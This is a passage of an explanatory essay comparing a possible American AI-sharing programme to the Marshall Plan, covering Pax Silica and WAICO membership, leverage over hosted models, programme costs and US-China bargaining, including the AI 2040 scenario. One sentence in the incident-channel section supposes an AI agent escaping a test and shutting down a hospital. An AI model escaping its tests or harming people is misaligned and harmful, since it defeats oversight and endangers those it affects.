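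Kazakhstan is more exposed to American pressure on some technologies than on others. Washington cannot recall the Meta models or easily take back the chips already in the supercomputers. It could stop licensing chips for Ekibastuz, where the minister in charge plans to open the first 186 megawatts in 2027. If it did so after Kazakhstan's government had paid for buildings and power lines, the project would be left unfinished, much as a vote in Congress could have left the French steel mill unfinished.

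Merely expelling Kazakhstan from Pax Silica would hurt it much less, because the Commerce Department decides on chip licences separately. Either penalty would hurt the United States too. Washington brought Kazakhstan into Pax Silica largely for its critical minerals, because it wants to buy less from China. An American company would also lose a $10 billion project. Kazakhstan thus has some of the bargaining power Tito had when Washington needed Yugoslavia to stay out of the Soviet bloc.

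So far, neither side has forced Kazakhstan to choose. RUSI still listed it as a member of both on 22 October, two months after the draft letter became public. Czechoslovakia, by contrast, gave in within two days of Moscow's order. But Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, says her country is in a "very precarious spot".

### Indonesia, Singapore and Saudi Arabia

Indonesia, which has nickel and copper, has joined WAICO. Mari Pangestu, the vice-chair of its National Economic Council, said the country should be able to belong to both groups and "choose the best system". Singapore, where Anthropic is setting up an office, is considering joining WAICO.

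Both countries now face stricter American rules on chips. In November Commerce announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese report that cites TechCrunch. The rule is meant to stop restricted countries such as China from getting chips or computing power through other countries. It does not formally punish anyone for joining WAICO, but Washington can now decide case by case how many chips these governments may buy, and could use that power to reward or penalise them.

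Saudi Arabia combines American and Chinese technology. It has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips, while its state-backed AI company, Humain, launched a platform in September that uses a Chinese open-weight model. The American packages are meant to prevent such mixing by supplying every layer at once. But from 30 November companies could apply for support for individual deals covering only the layers a buyer wants. That should help sell American products, but it may also make them easier to combine with Chinese ones.

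### Does making countries choose work?

The case for exclusivity is that a coalition cannot share sensitive technology or enforce export controls if some of its members also work with the rival. A chip licensed for export to Kazakhstan is less useful to Washington if Chinese companies can rent it. Making countries choose also shows investors and other members which countries they can rely on. Supporters can point out that, as of October, all but one of the Pax Silica signatories had stayed out of WAICO.

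That record is weaker than it looks. Japan and Australia already depended on the United States for defence and were unlikely to join a Chinese-led body anyway. Most members had also signed before anyone outside Washington knew of the draft letter, so the demand to choose cannot explain why they joined.

The case against exclusivity is that it loses countries that would otherwise have cooperated on some things. Imagine three governments that score each membership by what they expect to gain from it:

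| Government | American coalition | Chinese organisation | If it can join both | If it must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | Joins both | Joins the American coalition |
| B | 5 | 4 | Joins both | Joins the American coalition, narrowly |
| C | 4 | 5 | Joins both | Joins the Chinese organisation |

Under the rule, A and B partner only with Washington, but Washington loses C. It gains little from A, which was hardly involved with China. It gains more from B, but B could change its choice if China offered a little more or if Washington cut off B's access to another model. A better American offer would keep B and might win C too, without any threat. The scores also leave out a fourth option, joining neither side and building or adapting something of one's own.

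Governments can also obey the rule without changing much. Japan is one of Washington's closest partners in semiconductors and trusted AI, but Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor at Kyoto University of Foreign Studies, expects it to use cheap Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". A country's signature on the Pax Silica declaration is therefore a weak predictor of which models its hospitals and factories will run.

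The evidence so far fits hedging better than a split into two closed blocs. Indonesia and Saudi Arabia use what they can get from both sides, and Kazakhstan has not had to give up either membership. There was some hedging under the Marshall Plan too. Neutral Sweden and Switzerland belonged to the OEEC, and Finland borrowed American dollars without joining. But those arrangements lasted partly because Washington did not insist that every friendly country take its side in public.

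## How does AI differ from what the Marshall Plan gave?

Under the Marshall Plan, a country received wheat, coal and machines that an American agency had bought with tax money, and no other government could have sent as much. AI is easier to cut off than those goods, and it mostly belongs to companies. China offers it too, which is partly why governments can deal with both Washington and Beijing. Some of these differences would make an American offer cheaper or more powerful than the original, but others give a partner good reasons to turn it down.

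### What a donor can take back

Once French bakers had turned American wheat into bread, Washington could not recover it. The ECA could only hold back the next shipment. Some kinds of AI resemble the wheat in this respect more than others:

| What the donor supplies | Can the donor take it back? | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat or coal | No | More next year |
| A machine tool or power station | No | Some spare parts |
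| Hosted access to a model | Yes, almost at once | Access every day |
| Installed AI chips | Not easily | Software updates, repairs and, in time, new chips |
| An open-weight model | No | Chips and power to run it, and newer versions if it wants them |

Hosted access gives the donor much more leverage than Marshall aid did. If the ECA had stopped all deliveries to France, French mills could have run for a while on the cotton and coal they had in stock. A hospital that uses a hosted model to read its scans would notice a cutoff within the hour. The model's owner can also apply pressure in small amounts, by slowing the service down or keeping a country on an older version. Small threats are more believable because they are easier to carry out, just as the ECA could delay a month's counterpart funds more easily than it could end aid to France.

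A sensible government will think about this before it signs. In an invented example, a hosted model saves a country's hospitals $50 million a year, but losing it suddenly would cost them $200 million in cancelled operations and emergency hiring. If the chance of a cut-off in any year is p, the model is worth having only if

50(1 − p) > 200p

which is true when p is below 20%. Most American allies would probably have put the risk far lower than that before June 2026, when Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend its newest models for all foreigners.

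The hospitals could keep enough radiologists to manage without the model, but their salaries would use up much of the savings. So Washington has the most leverage over governments that trusted it enough to keep no backup. Each time it uses that leverage, other governments have more reason to prepare to be cut off.

A partner is safer with chips in its own data centre, since it can use them to run any model it has a copy of. Some researchers want to design chips that block certain jobs, such as training a model above a set size. A donor could then give chips away and still limit how they are used, though the recipient would have less reason to want them.

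### What do recipients lack?

Europe in 1947 had factories, trained workers and experienced civil servants, but not enough dollars. It also had a lot to learn about efficient production. A Senate staff member quoted by the Congressional Research Service reported that building a Renault in France took four times as many hours of work as building a Chevrolet in America. But French workers knew how to build cars, and they could use American steel as soon as it arrived. By the end of 1951, industrial production in the recipient countries was 55% higher than four years earlier. By the first half of 1953, their trade and payments with the dollar countries were roughly in balance.

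Germany and Japan are in a similar position today. They have engineers, reliable electricity and many workers who could use AI, but they depend on others for the best models and most of the chips. Many poorer countries lack much more. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) that two billion people have no internet access and that one person in ten lives on less than about $3 a day. A free medical model is of little use to a clinic with no connection and frequent power cuts, so a donor would have to start with cables and power lines.

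The philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are more hopeful about technology than about cash. They point out that mobile phones have supported incomes, education and public health in low-income countries, without the conditions and distortions that often accompany foreign aid. But phones spread partly because they were useful to people with little training. An AI model that gives a nurse wrong advice can do harm unless someone nearby knows enough to catch the mistake.

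Whether a gift of AI ends a shortage depends on its form. Suppose a donor has $120 million to help a country's hospitals read scans. It could pay an American company $30 million a year for a hosted model. After four years the money would run out, and the country would have to find $30 million a year in foreign currency or give up the service. Or the donor could spend the money on servers, an open-weight model and training for local engineers. The hospitals would then pay mostly for electricity and salaries, in their own currency, until the chips needed replacing.

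Hosted AI creates a small dollar gap because the partner has to keep buying it, as Europe had to buy American coal every winter. A local system is more like the Scottish alcohol plant that replaced an import. Congress wanted recipients to stop needing extraordinary help by 1952, so it would have preferred local systems. A donor that mainly wants to keep its partners close might prefer hosted AI, because a partner that no longer needs help is harder to influence. France, for example, had become much less cooperative about counterpart funds by the end of the Marshall Plan.

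### How large would an equivalent programme be?

The Marshall Foundation puts the aid at 1.2% of American output over the whole programme. American output will be $32.64 trillion in 2026, according to IMF forecasts in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). The same share today would be

1.2% × $32.64 trillion ≈ $390 billion a year

or nearly $1.6 trillion over four years. At the 1948 rate of 2%, it would be about $650 billion in a single year.

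These sums are far larger than the usual figure for the whole Marshall Plan, $143 billion in 2017 dollars. That is what the same wheat and machines would have cost at 2017 prices. The American economy has grown many times over since 1948, so giving up $143 billion would be a much smaller sacrifice now than the plan was then, and the share of output is the better guide to how generous the plan was.

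Aid of $390 billion would equal 3% of the combined output of Japan, Britain and India, compared with around 2% for the average Marshall Plan recipient. The three countries will together produce about $12.7 trillion this year, according to IMF forecasts reported by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 in *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026). Aid to smaller partners would cost much less. Voronoi counts dozens of economies that each produce less than $100 billion a year, and giving fifty of them aid worth 2% of output would cost under $100 billion.

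AI companies do not yet earn enough to pay for a full-sized programme. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put Anthropic's annualised revenue in the $10 billion range and said it had been growing tenfold each year. By the end of July the figure had passed $65 billion, according to a Reuters report that cited one source. Six companies that size would still have to give their entire revenue to reach $390 billion, and they need much of it for computing and staff.

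Tom's Hardware, using a Financial Times count, reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on data centres. That is nearly twice the yearly Marshall equivalent, but the companies are building for their own use and expect to earn the money back.

The wider economy shows only modest signs of the abundance that some forecasters expect from AI. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026), a blog post about an earlier estimate of 3.4%, puts the average since 1947 at 3.1%. The post found that AI investment was adding a lot to output, but that its net contribution was smaller because much of the equipment was imported. Most of the improvement on the previous quarter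 came from companies building up their stocks of unsold goods.

If growth stayed at 4.3% for a year, the economy would end that year about 1.2% larger than if it had grown at the average rate. The Marshall Plan cost about the same share of output, so one year's extra growth could cover a year of aid, but only if Americans gave away everything they had gained from it.

Much faster growth would make generosity easier. If its economy grows 3.1% a year, a country that gives away 1.2% of its output reaches any given level of income nearly five months later than it otherwise would. At 10% growth, the delay is about a month and a half. But a country can't use the output of the 2030s to build data centres in 2027. Deniz Igan of the IMF also warns of risks if markets expect too much of AI.

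The dollar value of shared AI is also a poor measure of what the giver gives up. Americans could no longer use the wheat they sent to France in 1948, but a company can share a copy of a model and keep its own. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of the three-point seat belt, which a Volvo engineer invented in 1959. Volvo let other carmakers use the design without paying royalties and could still use it in its own cars. Running a model does use up chips and electricity, though. If a company gave ten million foreign students access that normally sold for $20 a month, the gift would be worth $2.4 billion a year at list price, but the extra computing might cost only a third of that.

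### Who owns the gains?

Congress raised the money for Marshall aid through taxes, and the ECA used it to buy what Europe needed. The gains from AI go mainly to the companies that build and run it, their shareholders and their customers, so the US government would have to obtain some of those gains before it could share them.

Washington could tax AI companies. The federal tax on company profits is 21%, so raising $390 billion a year from AI alone would take nearly $1.9 trillion of extra taxable profit. That is almost thirty times Anthropic's annualised revenue in July. Companies can also deduct much of their data-centre spending from their taxable profits. Washington could raise other taxes or borrow, but then it would be sharing American wealth in general. It had a budget surplus in 1948 but now borrows more than a trillion dollars a year.

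The government could also own part of the companies. In 2025 it converted grants to the chip maker Intel into a stake of about 10%. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare ways for a state to share the gains with its own citizens if AI can do most human work. The state could pay them cash, provide free services, give them shares, or hold shares in a public fund and pass on the dividends. Trammell and Ho rank these options mainly by how much control citizens get over the companies' assets. People who receive cash depend on the state to keep sending it, while shareholders can vote and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad.

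The ranking also works for countries, although Trammell and Ho do not apply it to them. Portugal would need a new vote in Congress for each yearly grant, but not for dividends on shares it already held. Shares would be safer for Portugal than hosted access, but the United States could freeze them, as it froze Yugoslavia's gold during the war. Portugal would also get no dividends from a company that put all its earnings into data centres, although it might be able to sell the shares at a profit.

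Buying access or computing time from American companies would most resemble what the ECA did. It would also give those companies a reason to lobby for the programme, as farmers and shipping unions did in 1948. Buying chips for partners might win fewer supporters at home because foreign factories make most advanced chips.

Export licences are the easiest thing for Washington to offer because they cost the Treasury almost nothing and need no vote in Congress, as the deal with Qatar shows. But a licence only lets a partner spend its own money. It is valuable because the United States restricts chip exports, so a partner may be relieved to get one without feeling helped.

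Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because birthplace is a matter of luck and partly because inventors build on knowledge from all over the world. They therefore reject the idea that a country's AI gains are its own to trade. If they are right, a Kenyan patient has the same claim to a cure found with American AI whether or not Kenya sides with the United States. Their argument strongly supports sharing AI but gives little support to a Marshall Plan, which would make the benefits depend on a government's allegiance.

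They concede that their argument from human rights loses force once people's basic needs are met. A donor could accept the argument for basic needs by giving everyone medical and farming tools, while keeping its most powerful systems for partners. It would lose some bargaining power, but it would not have to threaten to cut off hospitals' tools.

### Jobs, taxes and military uses

American machines replaced some farm workers in Italy, but the provinces that received the most aid also gained jobs in industry and services. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI able to replace human labour would instead make factories and data centres more important relative to workers. Societies would then have less incentive to look after people, and those who already had power would become harder to challenge.

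A partner country could be hurt well before AI replaced most labour, though this is a forecast. Suppose a country's call centres earn $2 billion a year from foreign clients, who then hand half the work to AI running on American servers. The country loses $1 billion a year in export earnings and, if a fifth of that went to taxes, $200 million in government revenue. Marshall aid helped countries earn or save dollars, but here American AI would open a dollar gap.

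Refusing American aid would not save the call centres, because their clients can switch to AI anyway. The country would need outside help more than before, and its voters would have more reason to resent the donor. 财联社 reports that Igan expects AI investment, along with favourable shifts in trade prices, to widen the differences between economies. A donor would help the call-centre workers more by paying for retraining or making up some of the lost tax revenue than by offering free access to the model that replaced them.

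Many AI systems also have military uses. A model that finds weaknesses in a bank's software can help the bank fix them or an army break in. Steel and machine tools had military uses too, which is why Congress tried to keep them from reaching the Soviet bloc. When a model runs on its owner's servers, the owner can watch for misuse, which the ECA could not do once a lathe was in a factory. But the owner may also see what a foreign ministry or hospital asks the model, which few governments would welcome.

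Because AI can be misused, Washington can most safely share the best systems with countries it trusts, such as Britain or Japan, which already have reasons to side with the United States. It would offer an older or more restricted version to a government that is still deciding, such as Indonesia's, even though that is the kind of government it most needs to persuade.

### A rival with something to offer

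Moscow could not match the Marshall Plan, because the Soviet Union had a much smaller economy than the United States and its own war damage to repair. China is a much stronger competitor. Its output this year will be about two-thirds of America's, according to IMF figures cited by Voronoi, and its companies publish capable open-weight models.

A rival's model does not have to be as good as the American one to weaken Washington's position. Suppose the hospitals that would save $50 million a year with the American model could save $35 million with a Chinese open-weight model, which nobody could switch off. The American model is now the better choice only if

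50(1 − p) − 200p > 35

which is true when p is below 6%. Without the Chinese model, the hospitals could have accepted a risk of up to 20%.

Washington could respond by offering a better model or a firmer guarantee of access. It could also pay American companies to release more open-weight models. Open-weight models would remove the risk of a cut-off, and with it the leverage that made hosted access attractive to Washington.

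China has less to offer in chips, where the United States and its allies still control most of the supply chain. Export licences therefore give Washington more leverage than access to models does, at least over countries that want to train their own AI. Running an existing model for a few hundred hospitals takes far fewer chips than training a new one, so a country with modest plans could manage with the chips it already has.

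Even a government that prefers American AI can use Chinese models as a bargaining tool. It can ask Washington for a lower price or a promise of uninterrupted access, and it can adopt the Chinese models if it gets neither.

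## Could a rival accept a share of AI's gains?

Washington can bargain with some governments by offering its models, but China has frontier AI companies of its own and Washington treats it as the main competitor. Some proposals for sharing AI's gains are still intended both to keep partners such as Japan close and to persuade China to hold back. The Marshall Plan kept its partners but did not win over the Soviet Union, because Stalin wanted credits without inspection and without loosening his hold on eastern Europe.

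Keeping partners and winning over a rival can conflict. Washington keeps partners partly by building supply chains with them that exclude China, which gives Beijing less reason to trust an American offer. If Washington instead gave Beijing a say over the best American models, Japan or Taiwan might ask what they had gained by staying loyal.

### When is an offer worth taking?

A government has good reason to accept an offer of AI if

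q × V − C > R

V is the offer's yearly value if it arrives, and q is the chance that it keeps arriving. C is what the government would give up by meeting the conditions. R is what it could gain without the deal, from another supplier or from its own companies.

As an illustration, suppose Washington offers a partner AI worth $10 billion a year, with a 90% chance that access continues. The conditions cost the partner $2 billion a year, and it could gain $4 billion a year by using Chinese models instead. The offer is worth 0.9 × $10 billion − $2 billion = $7 billion a year, so the partner accepts. If an order like the one that switched off Anthropic's models in June lowers the chance to 50%, the offer is worth only $3 billion a year, and the partner does better with the Chinese models.

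In 1948 this sum favoured the United States, because R was small without another source of dollars and vague promises kept C low.

### What a rival also counts

Imagine a deal that makes the United States richer by 30 and the other country richer by 10. Denmark would be pleased with it. A Chinese official would ask what Washington meant to do with its larger gain, and would expect some of it to go on weapons. So a rival also subtracts L, its loss of relative position:

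q × V − C − L > R

Suppose Washington offers a rival benefits worth 100, with a 50% chance that they keep arriving. The rival would lose 10 by meeting the conditions, and it could gain 30 without the deal.

| Case | Value of the offer | Does it beat 30? |
|---|---|---|
| The rival ignores its relative position | 50 − 10 = 40 | Yes |
| It counts a loss of position of 25 | 50 − 10 − 25 = 15 | No |
| Washington raises the offer to 140 | 70 − 10 − 25 = 35 | Yes |
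| The chance of delivery rises to 70% | 70 − 10 − 25 = 35 | Yes |
| The loss of position falls to 5 | 50 − 10 − 5 = 35 | Yes |

Washington can therefore reach the same result by paying more, becoming easier to trust or giving up some of its lead. But nobody can measure L, and a suspicious government may assume it is so high that no payment would be enough.

Both governments talk as if L were large. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee, an analyst quoted in the article, thinks each side wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it.

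Chip sales offer some evidence of how China behaves. Chinese companies can buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, with a licence, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also thought Chinese chip makers were probably many years behind. If he is right, China is passing up better chips now to avoid needing American permission later. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times expect further American curbs to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, which would raise R and make the next American offer less attractive.

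### Sharing benefits or sharing power

Benefit-sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver much as it was. If Chinese hospitals used a hosted American model to read scans, patients would gain, but Washington could still cut the service off. Giving Beijing a frontier model's parameters, or a vote on whether to train the next one, would be power-sharing, which changes the balance. The distinction isn't sharp, because a large enough payment that nobody could take back would also make a rival stronger.

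A share of AI's gains might be enough to persuade China to give up one dangerous line of research, but persuading it to limit its whole frontier programme would be much harder. Suppose China stopped training new models for five years in return for hosted access to American ones. By the end, its factories and hospitals would depend on systems that Washington could switch off, and its own models would be five years out of date. Refusing a deal would then be worse for China than before, so Washington could offer less and China would have to accept it.

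This is why Justen thinks such a limit might require power-sharing. If China expected to fall permanently behind, it might even see a reason to attack American data centres before that happened.

Power-sharing lowers L, but the United States counts a stronger China against the deal. The two can agree only if the deal creates something both want, most likely safety. Suppose each government believes that an unrestrained race carries a 10% chance each year of a disaster it would count as a loss of 500, and that a deal would halve that chance. The deal is then worth an extra 25 to each. This raises the value of the original offer to the rival in the table from 15 to 40, so it accepts. A rival that doesn't believe in the danger still values the offer at 15 and refuses.

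### Would the leader keep its word?

The United States kept paying for the Marshall Plan because it needed allies against Moscow. A country far enough ahead in AI might no longer need allies. If AI gave it new weapons, a much larger economy and a defence against nuclear missiles, other countries could no longer punish it for breaking a promise.

A rival can foresee this and may therefore reject a deal that both sides would prefer to a race. Better AI does not necessarily make a deal easier. If progress doubles what the leader could give but halves the chance that it will, the rival's expected share (q × V) stays the same while its loss of position grows. The leader may also doubt that the rival will keep the deal, because the rival might train a model in secret.

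Justen suggests several remedies, most of them familiar from arms control. One is a phased deal, in which each side takes small, reversible steps. China might halt its largest training runs for six months but keep its data centres and staff, and start again if the American benefits stopped. This works as long as six months makes little difference. If American companies kept training during the pause, China would restart from further behind, so either both sides would have to pause or the phases would have to be very short.

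In an escrow arrangement, a side deposits something valuable with a third party and loses it if it breaks the deal. A government that has deposited $200 billion has no reason to cheat for a gain of $100 billion, but it might cheat for lasting military superiority. The deposit also has to be out of the leader's reach, which is a problem for dollar assets because Washington can freeze most of them. A copy of the leader's newest model would be a stronger deposit, but it would also be an attractive target for theft.

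Outside inspectors, like those of the IAEA, could count chips and check what large data centres were training. That would reassure both sides. But inspectors can only report a violation, so they have to catch it while other countries can still respond.

A treaty would reduce the ordinary risk that a new president changes course, because the Senate has to approve it and any withdrawal is public. Presidents have still left arms treaties, and George W. Bush withdrew from the one limiting missile defences in 2002. If a country had a decisive advantage, no court could make it comply.

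Of these remedies, only shared control could prevent either side from gaining such an advantage. The two governments might jointly own the data centres that train the most advanced models, and each could have the power to halt the work. A government that broke the agreement would then lose the project as well. But each could also use its veto to extract concessions, or secretly build a project of its own.

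### What *AI 2040* offers China

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a bargain that relies heavily on shared power. Its six authors recommend this course, which they call Plan A, but do not expect events to follow it closely. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way. Companies would otherwise have built it in 2030, but the deal delays it until 2040.

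Under Plan A, China gains mainly from the end of the American lead, because all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. A rival that can read the leader's research and train comparable models has less to fear from a broken promise, and Washington could not take back research it had already published. Plan A thus lowers L and raises q. Other countries could also see what the leading companies were doing and help enforce the limits, and some of the companies that caught up would be theirs.

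The plan also relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase adapted from nuclear deterrence. A country that tried to break away would risk losing the data centres it needed to do so. This is a stronger penalty than escrow, but only while neither side can protect its data centres from the other.

Plan A also promises a great deal of money. A reader's comment on the launch post, *AI 2040* by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), quotes a footnote in which the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, partly because of a "Citizen's Dividend". An offer on that scale would make V enormous, but Beijing could not tell from the offer alone who would be stronger at the end, so the open research matters more to the bargain.

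The United States would have to give up its lead, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump has made clear he does not want to share it with China. Another reader, Tóth Csaba, objects on the launch post that Plan A never states its political assumptions. By 2028 American leaders would have to believe that a race to superintelligence was under way and that AI policy could not be separated from China policy, but Tóth thinks most politicians see the two as unrelated. The objection is serious because the safety gain of 25 in the sum above exists only for a government that believes in the danger.

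Tóth also doubts that leaders who did believe in it would leave the technology with private companies, and thinks a government takeover is more likely. A government that owned the companies could still negotiate a deal with Beijing, but it might be less willing to publish their research.

Beijing's reaction to an American call for an AI slowdown is hard to interpret. After Amodei made one in September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). But Amodei had also asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China and preserve the American lead. Beijing was rejecting a slowdown that would leave it behind, which is quite different from what Plan A proposes.

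### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have started much smaller, with talks on AI. They had last held official talks on the subject in May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao, who works on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants practical cooperation to continue alongside competition. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to new talks in Beijing in May 2026. Guo said afterwards that the two leading AI powers needed to work together on both development and governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments held the first session that September during trade negotiations in the United States, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

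At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on 25 September, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence" where Beijing uses "AI".

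The United States and China could both accept an agreement to warn each other about serious AI incidents, because it would require little of them and hardly affect who leads in AI. Neither would give the other any models, chips or money. The warnings could still prevent retaliation. If an American company's AI agent escaped a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing would have to guess whether it was under attack unless it received a quick, believable warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on.

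Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" on 28 September and said China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, however, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

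In a speech before that trip, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026, from the Russian state news agency Sputnik). This would be a modest form of benefit-sharing, because a better safety test protects everyone a faulty model might harm, and the country that shares the test can keep using it.

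Competition continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as relations currently allow. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country that believes this places a high value on remaining independent.

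In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Such a promise doesn't reduce either side's lead, but it is very hard to check from outside. By 28 November neither government had explained how the promise would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).
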